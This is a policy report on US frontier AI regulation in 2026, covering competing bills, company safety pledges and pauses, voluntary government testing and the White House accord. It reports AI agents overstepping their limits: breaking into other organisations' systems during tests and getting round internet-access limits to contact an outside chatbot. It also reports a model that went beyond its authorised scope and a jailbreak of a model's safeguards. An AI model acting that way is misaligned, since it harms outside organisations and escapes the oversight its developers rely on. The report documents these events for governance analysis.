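Suppose an evaluator tells a very large developer on a Monday that a model it is testing could break out and attack hospital networks on its own, possibly killing more than 50 people.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce by Thursday. The Secretary could order the company to stop using the model that day, or only to cut off the model's internet access. The bill specifically allows an order even if the company could solve the problem another way. Even if the company thought the evaluator was wrong, it would have to comply while it argued its case to the department. If the order was a mistake, the company could lose up to 45 days of work on the model before a court looked at the evidence.

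Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would have to show that no alternative would work to justify completely suspending a model. It could not do so if, for example, disconnecting the model from the internet would make it safe. Even if no alternative would work, the agency would still have to convince a judge, and the developer could legally keep the model running until the judge ruled.

Going to court need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. The agency would probably have more trouble proving its case. An evaluator may be able to show that a model can attack a hospital without being able to show when it will, or that no other safeguard would stop it.

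The triggers may also differ more than they appear to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a Secretary could argue that a risk exists today even if the attack might not happen for a year. An official could try the same argument under Anthropic's draft, but would have to make it to a judge who owed the agency no deference.

### The critics

Safety groups disliked the preemption in the June draft. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum standards in state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but said this did not justify blocking state safeguards, such as child safety laws. The July bill partly met that objection by explicitly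 protecting child safety laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was accordingly more favorable than Carson had been in June, but did not endorse the bill.

Anthropic's draft got a worse reception than the FRONTIER Act. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the draft had put the company on the defensive. Mowshowitz called it "unacceptable" to push such a bill in the final weeks of a Republican Congress. He thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. He acknowledged that he had not read the bill when he wrote this and was relying on people who had.

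Calvin thought that passing the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does, even though it adds audits and incident reports. He thinks it would stop state courts from suspending a model to protect people from an imminent catastrophe. A month later, California asked a state court to change how OpenAI tests its models, so the powers of state courts over AI developers already matter in practice.

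Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, and in places weaker than state law, for example on reporting deadlines and on models that companies use internally. If he is right, the preemption in Anthropic's bill fails the standard Anthropic set in its own framework. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also criticised the draft.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, was more favourable, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and giving Anthropic credit for writing one at all. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors better access to information, although he saw constitutional problems with how it did so. But he found it "kind of wild" that nobody would license the auditors. Without licences, he argued, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.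 Anthropic might choose a good auditor anyway, but it would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

The opposite accusation is that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own position. David Sacks had been making this charge since 2025, and Axios expected others to repeat it after the June essay. The October draft fits that theory poorly, because a company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose unlicensed auditors and almost no power to write new rules. Anthropic's preference for light enforcement is easier to explain as a wish to avoid being stopped itself.

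Anthropic's Anthony Cimino responded to the critics by promising changes, so the October text may not be the company's final position.

### The case for a judge

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that a president could abuse an emergency power over AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can fire at any time, could shut down a company's best model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. If Anthropic's best model brought in half of its revenue, the company would lose about $4 billion, even if the department later admitted it was wrong. The threat of a shutdown alone might make a company change its policies.

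Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Afterwards it wrote that officials should block a model only through a fair and transparent process. Bullock, who would prefer a stronger bill, accepted that limiting the shutdown and rulemaking powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. A hostile administration could also misuse licensing by approving only evaluators it expected to be tough on a particular company.

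Fear of political abuse by the federal executive explains much of Anthropic's draft, but not its limits on states. State judges do not work for the President, so that fear alone would give Anthropic little reason to take powers away from state courts.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with the letter that Anthropic sent to California's governor the day before Politico's report. The federal draft would apparently block the court-ordered suspensions that the letter proposed for California, and it would have developers pay evaluators directly instead of through a state-managed fund. Anthropic may see strong state laws as a stopgap until Congress acts, and it may have weakened the federal draft to attract Republican votes, but neither explains why it would accept a federal law weaker than the state law it was asking for.

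As a compromise, Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to approve the order within a few days. The government could then respond quickly to a real emergency, and a company targeted for political reasons would not have to wait up to 45 days for a court. The government would need to be able to meet the judge's standard of proof, or the emergency power would be useless after the first few days.

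### What the other companies want

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, the day after Trump's executive order, as Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has since called for mandatory federal safety rules, so the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now officially support binding national regulation. They have differed publicly mainly over how to achieve it. OpenAI wants Congress to build on state laws that resemble each other.

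This approach gives OpenAI a reason to oppose states that go further than the others. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, and it suggested a requirement closer to one in an Illinois bill. Anthropic's support for that Massachusetts bill is another sign that it has asked more of the states than it asks of Congress in its federal draft.

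The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are harder to establish. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. This is good evidence that the companies want fewer state rules, but it does not show whether they would accept licensed evaluators or an emergency power in return for a national standard.

### Where the bills stand

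The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day Trahan introduced it. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, Trahan would have to reintroduce it, presumably with the minimum standards for state laws that she proposed in November. Anthropic's draft would need a member of Congress to sponsor it.

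In September, people involved thought another bill had the only realistic chance of passing before 2027. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was writing it with Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. In late October, the financial news feed Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, Anthropic helped to delay a binding federal law, although it has campaigned harder for one than any other company. Whether this counts against Anthropic depends on whether it was asking for stronger enforcement or for more protection from enforcement.

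## Company safety pledges and the pauses of 2026

Until Congress acts, American developers set most of the limits on how they train and test their models. Laws such as SB 53 require a company to follow its published safety framework, but the company can still rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its best-known promise. That summer, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies then stopped some of their work.

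### How a safety policy works

A company safety policy is a set of conditional promises. The company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model crosses one of these capability thresholds, the company must add particular safeguards before going further.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model under Level 3, with filters to block dangerous answers and better protection against theft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions.

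Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model with High capability would make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and one with Critical capability would open a new route. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, according to The Decoder. Under the framework's April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

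Both companies also allowed themselves to relax their pledges if a rival did not hold back. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". That last condition seems to stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a reckless rival's level, but it could still lower them most of the way there. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

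Anthropic widened its exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

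### What Anthropic dropped in February

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). In place of the pledge, the policy relies on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some external review.

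Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred letting the company respond flexibly over binding it in advance, according to Semafor.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, as Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always kept the right to amend the policy, and that the 2024 exception already allowed for reckless rivals. But the pledge was useful mainly because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it for the same reason that a pause would hurt.

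The race model predicts roughly this, since a team that promises safety on its own gains by relaxing once its rivals carry on. In the model the team would relax quietly, but Anthropic published the change and its reasons. It released four more versions of the policy by 8 July. According to Anthropic, one of these let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Outsiders therefore gained some say over how Anthropic's risks are reviewed, but they lost the clearest promise about what it would do if those risks were too high.

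A company may be able to abandon some of its voluntary safety practices without violating California's SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties, and OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### The incidents and the pauses

In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, had kept to its initial belief that it was in a simulation, which Anthropic called "motivated reasoning". OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review what had happened.

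The incidents exposed a weakness in policies that focus on release. Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for Critical models, but OpenAI classified no model as Critical until 1 September, when it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating.

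The table lists what the two companies stopped. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September entries come from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The November entries come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

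| Company | What it stopped | When it became public | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations | 31 August | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Several weeks |
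| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | 30 November | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | 30 November | No fixed end |

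Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. OpenAI said the pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

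### The calls to slow down

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, writing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic meant it. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

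After the incidents, employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the August pauses. Fortune reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly behaved group of agents might do. The attack did minimal damage, but he feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth within six to twelve months.

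He thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show deception and cheating, so researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as some bank regulators keep supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to do this whatever its rivals did.
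2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments might have to exempt them from competition law for this purpose.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and deal with the risk of secret cheating.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's proposal is much weaker because both companies' agents had escaped during testing, not after release.

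Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay one model by itself, as Meta did, but that doesn't address Amodei's worry about the pace of the whole industry. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times saw the idea as an attempt to protect American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

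Other critics objected to the call for a slowdown because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead in the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares. A general slowdown would have suited it well. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, later repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it off.

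On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation. His proposals included having regulators block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every frontier developer. Amodei also said that a federal law should mostly set a minimum for state rules, which seems to conflict with the preemption in Anthropic's October draft bill.

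He also wanted the law to slow recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety research but not to improve future frontier models. Anthropic would start by voluntarily waiting 14 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought this was pitiful. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85. He assumed, optimistically, that the dangerous phase would take six more generations of Claude, and calculated that six waits of 14 days would still add only 84 days. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control",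 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, along with shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That promise commits a company to little as long as the company decides when control is at risk.

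### Which promises the companies kept

By December both companies had outside evaluators at work or under contract, but neither had clearly given them the access it promised. The September plan would have given evaluators access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and let them publish with few restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to that of its employees. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

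OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gives each group access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is narrower than an employee's access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, which falls short of the ongoing presence Amodei described. Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

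OpenAI presented these agreements as meeting the voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that they did not meet that pledge. He later wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His criticism of OpenAI is based on published terms, but his criticism of Anthropic is harder to judge because Anthropic says the access is employee-like and has only begun to provide it.

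Evaluators also need more than access to be useful. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. In Amodei's plan, evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments and report what they find, but the company still makes the decisions.

An earlier METR study shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the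 company had "redacted a lot", partly to avoid giving others a guide to going faster.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood relative to that policy. METR's finding shows how much Anthropic would have to slow down just to return to its pace of a year earlier. It doesn't show that the company broke its September promise, because METR mostly measured progress made before the essay.

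### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not said how large that cost was. The August pauses probably required little sacrifice. They lasted weeks, customers could keep using existing models, and any competent company would want to know how its agents had escaped before running more of them.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since OpenAI had planned to release it within weeks. But businesses would have been wary of a model that went beyond its instructions, and OpenAI could have been liable for what the model did. So even if OpenAI cared only about profit, it would have had good reasons to hold the model back.

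Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If its next model would have raised revenue by 20%, a hypothetical figure, selling it six weeks later would cost the company roughly $1.6 billion, or 9% of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic could recover some of this by using the spare computing power to serve customers.

Losing ground to competitors may matter more. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic gave up as much progress in those six weeks as it used to make in twelve.

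Security needs explain the August and September pauses well. They explain the November delay less well, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it. The company did benefit from the delay, since it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Some of that work would have saved the company at least as much money as it cost, by preventing theft or another embarrassing escape.

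Legal exposure is a plausible motive for both companies. If OpenAI had carried on and its agents had attacked someone else, a court could much more easily have found the company reckless. California was already investigating OpenAI by October and sued it in November. The pauses could still have been sincere, but this motive suggests that the threat of enforcement can change a company's conduct before any court has ruled.

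The share offering could explain Anthropic's September essay, which presented the company as responsible while it prepared to sell shares. It explains the delay poorly, since Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began and too late to attract buyers to the offering. He may have waited because he expected buyers to dislike the delay, but then he must have thought it would hurt the company. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since the shares were up about 8% that morning, although other news could explain the rise.

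Nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm that it would otherwise have started pretraining in November. If it would have, the delay is the best evidence in this episode that a company gave something up for safety, because no incident forced Anthropic to act and it didn't wait for its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, but he has also said pretraining will wait longer if the company's safety and security work still falls short in January. An extension would be stronger evidence of commitment to safety than the first six weeks of the pause, because by then Anthropic would be losing its lead.

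## Voluntary government testing and the White House accord

The federal government has usually tested frontier models with their developers' consent. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that kept this testing voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive that made Anthropic take two models offline.

### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect the models against theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made similar promises that September (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*), and nobody had the power to check whether any of the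 companies kept their promises.

President Biden turned part of this into a legal duty in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries it needs for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but they did not need permission to release anything. Republican critics said Biden was stretching a law meant for emergencies. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

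The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the centre, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

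CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, but voluntary testing has produced useful results. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model itself could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and it had every reason to, since the repair was cheap and protected its own customers. Voluntary testing is harder to rely on when the right response to a finding is to hold back a profitable model.

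### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it after calls from David Sacks and technology executives, according to press reports relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

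The order he did sign is short. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
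2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before its public release. The government could therefore get a model much more than 30 days before ordinary customers do. Press reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, instead describe the 30 days as a period before release.

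The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part, and it does not let officials delay a model that does badly in the tests. It also states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify it for testing.

The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, which acts through the NSA. Commerce is only one of several bodies they must consult, and the order does not mention CAISI. The NSA is a sensible choice for testing cyber capabilities because it knows classified attack methods that no company could test for by itself. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may want to use a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. The order calls for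 restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the details to officials.

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework, but would not publish it or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests and the threshold are also secret, so a developer outside that group may have to ask the government whether the scheme is meant for it.

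### The June suspension

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 anywhere in the world. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a similar one with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned other developers that they might need controls for checking nationality.

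The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak and told the government.

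Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic is right, the suspension did very little for security. But the government has not published its evidence, and officials may have worried less about the flaws in the demonstration than about what else the technique could get the model to produce.

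Commerce's legal authority came from export controls. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, and they let Commerce tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. It is much less clear that they cover access to a model over the internet, because the customer receives only the model's answers and Commerce had advised companies for years that remote use of software is not normally an export. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the directive raised this question across the industry.

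No court ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. The company might have struggled in court anyway, since the main export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency.

On 26 June Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. He also said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds a lot like the approval requirement Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier. But the order said only that its testing section created no such requirement. It did not change agencies' other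 legal powers, so it did not forbid them from requiring approval.

### Can a company say no?

The White House made a similar request of OpenAI that month, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It probably complied despite this objection because it was worried about the consequences of refusing. The government had just shut down its main rival's best models. OpenAI may also have thought a limited release was prudent. Anthropic had chosen one for an earlier version of Mythos in April, before Trump's order.

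A company can have reason to join the voluntary scheme even if the review delays a model for longer than a suspension would. The review might take 30 days, whereas Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks. But a suspension does more damage per day, because customers have already built their work around the model and nobody knows when it will return. A review can also run alongside tests that the developer would do anyway.

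Joining does not rule out a suspension either. Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before releasing it. The order does not promise that developers can sell a reviewed model without interference.

The government also has power as a customer because it can end a supplier's contracts. In March the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that could put off commercial customers too. The law firm Taft told clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part in the review might become an industry norm.

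The scheme is therefore voluntary in law, but a large developer would take a serious risk by refusing. This gives the government some of the influence it would have under a binding rule, without the published standard, deadlines or right of appeal that normally come with one. The government could treat a company it dislikes more harshly without having to explain why. This gives developers good reason to want a statute, and Anthropic asked for one in its statement on the suspension. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

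### The White House accord

After the summer's security incidents, the administration turned from testing models to asking how companies control them. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign.

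The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed in September | Date set in December |
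|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
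| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers training as well as release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. But companies that already have safety teams and outside evaluators need to do little more to comply, and they set the standards themselves. The accord provides no government auditor or common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can pick their own evaluators, decide whether to publish the findings, and break the agreement without penalty, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*. Trump nonetheless called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way", Business Today reports.

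A company that falsely claimed to comply could still be sued. Regulators can sue over false statements to customers, which is part of what California alleges against OpenAI, and investors can sue over false statements made to them. A company can limit this risk by promising little or by admitting that it has changed its mind.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to continue the work. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

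By mid-October the force had started work, with a 120-day period that should end in February. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Neither the accord nor any federal AI statute requires such reports, so the warning relies on the same informal pressure as the testing scheme.

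### Why both sides prefer voluntary arrangements

The administration's stated reason is competition. In the June order, Trump credited America's lead in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". There are also practical reasons. An executive order doesn't need 60 votes in the Senate, and officials can change a classified test as soon as models improve. Informal arrangements leave the administration free to decide case by case, as it did in June.

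Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. Companies also have reason to like it because they keep control over who audits them and what the public learns, and working with the government gives them access to cyberattack and weapons expertise that they cannot hire. Anthropic signed even though it wanted a statute. It was already arranging outside evaluations, so signing required little extra work, and refusing would have drawn attention while it was suing the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares.

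### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

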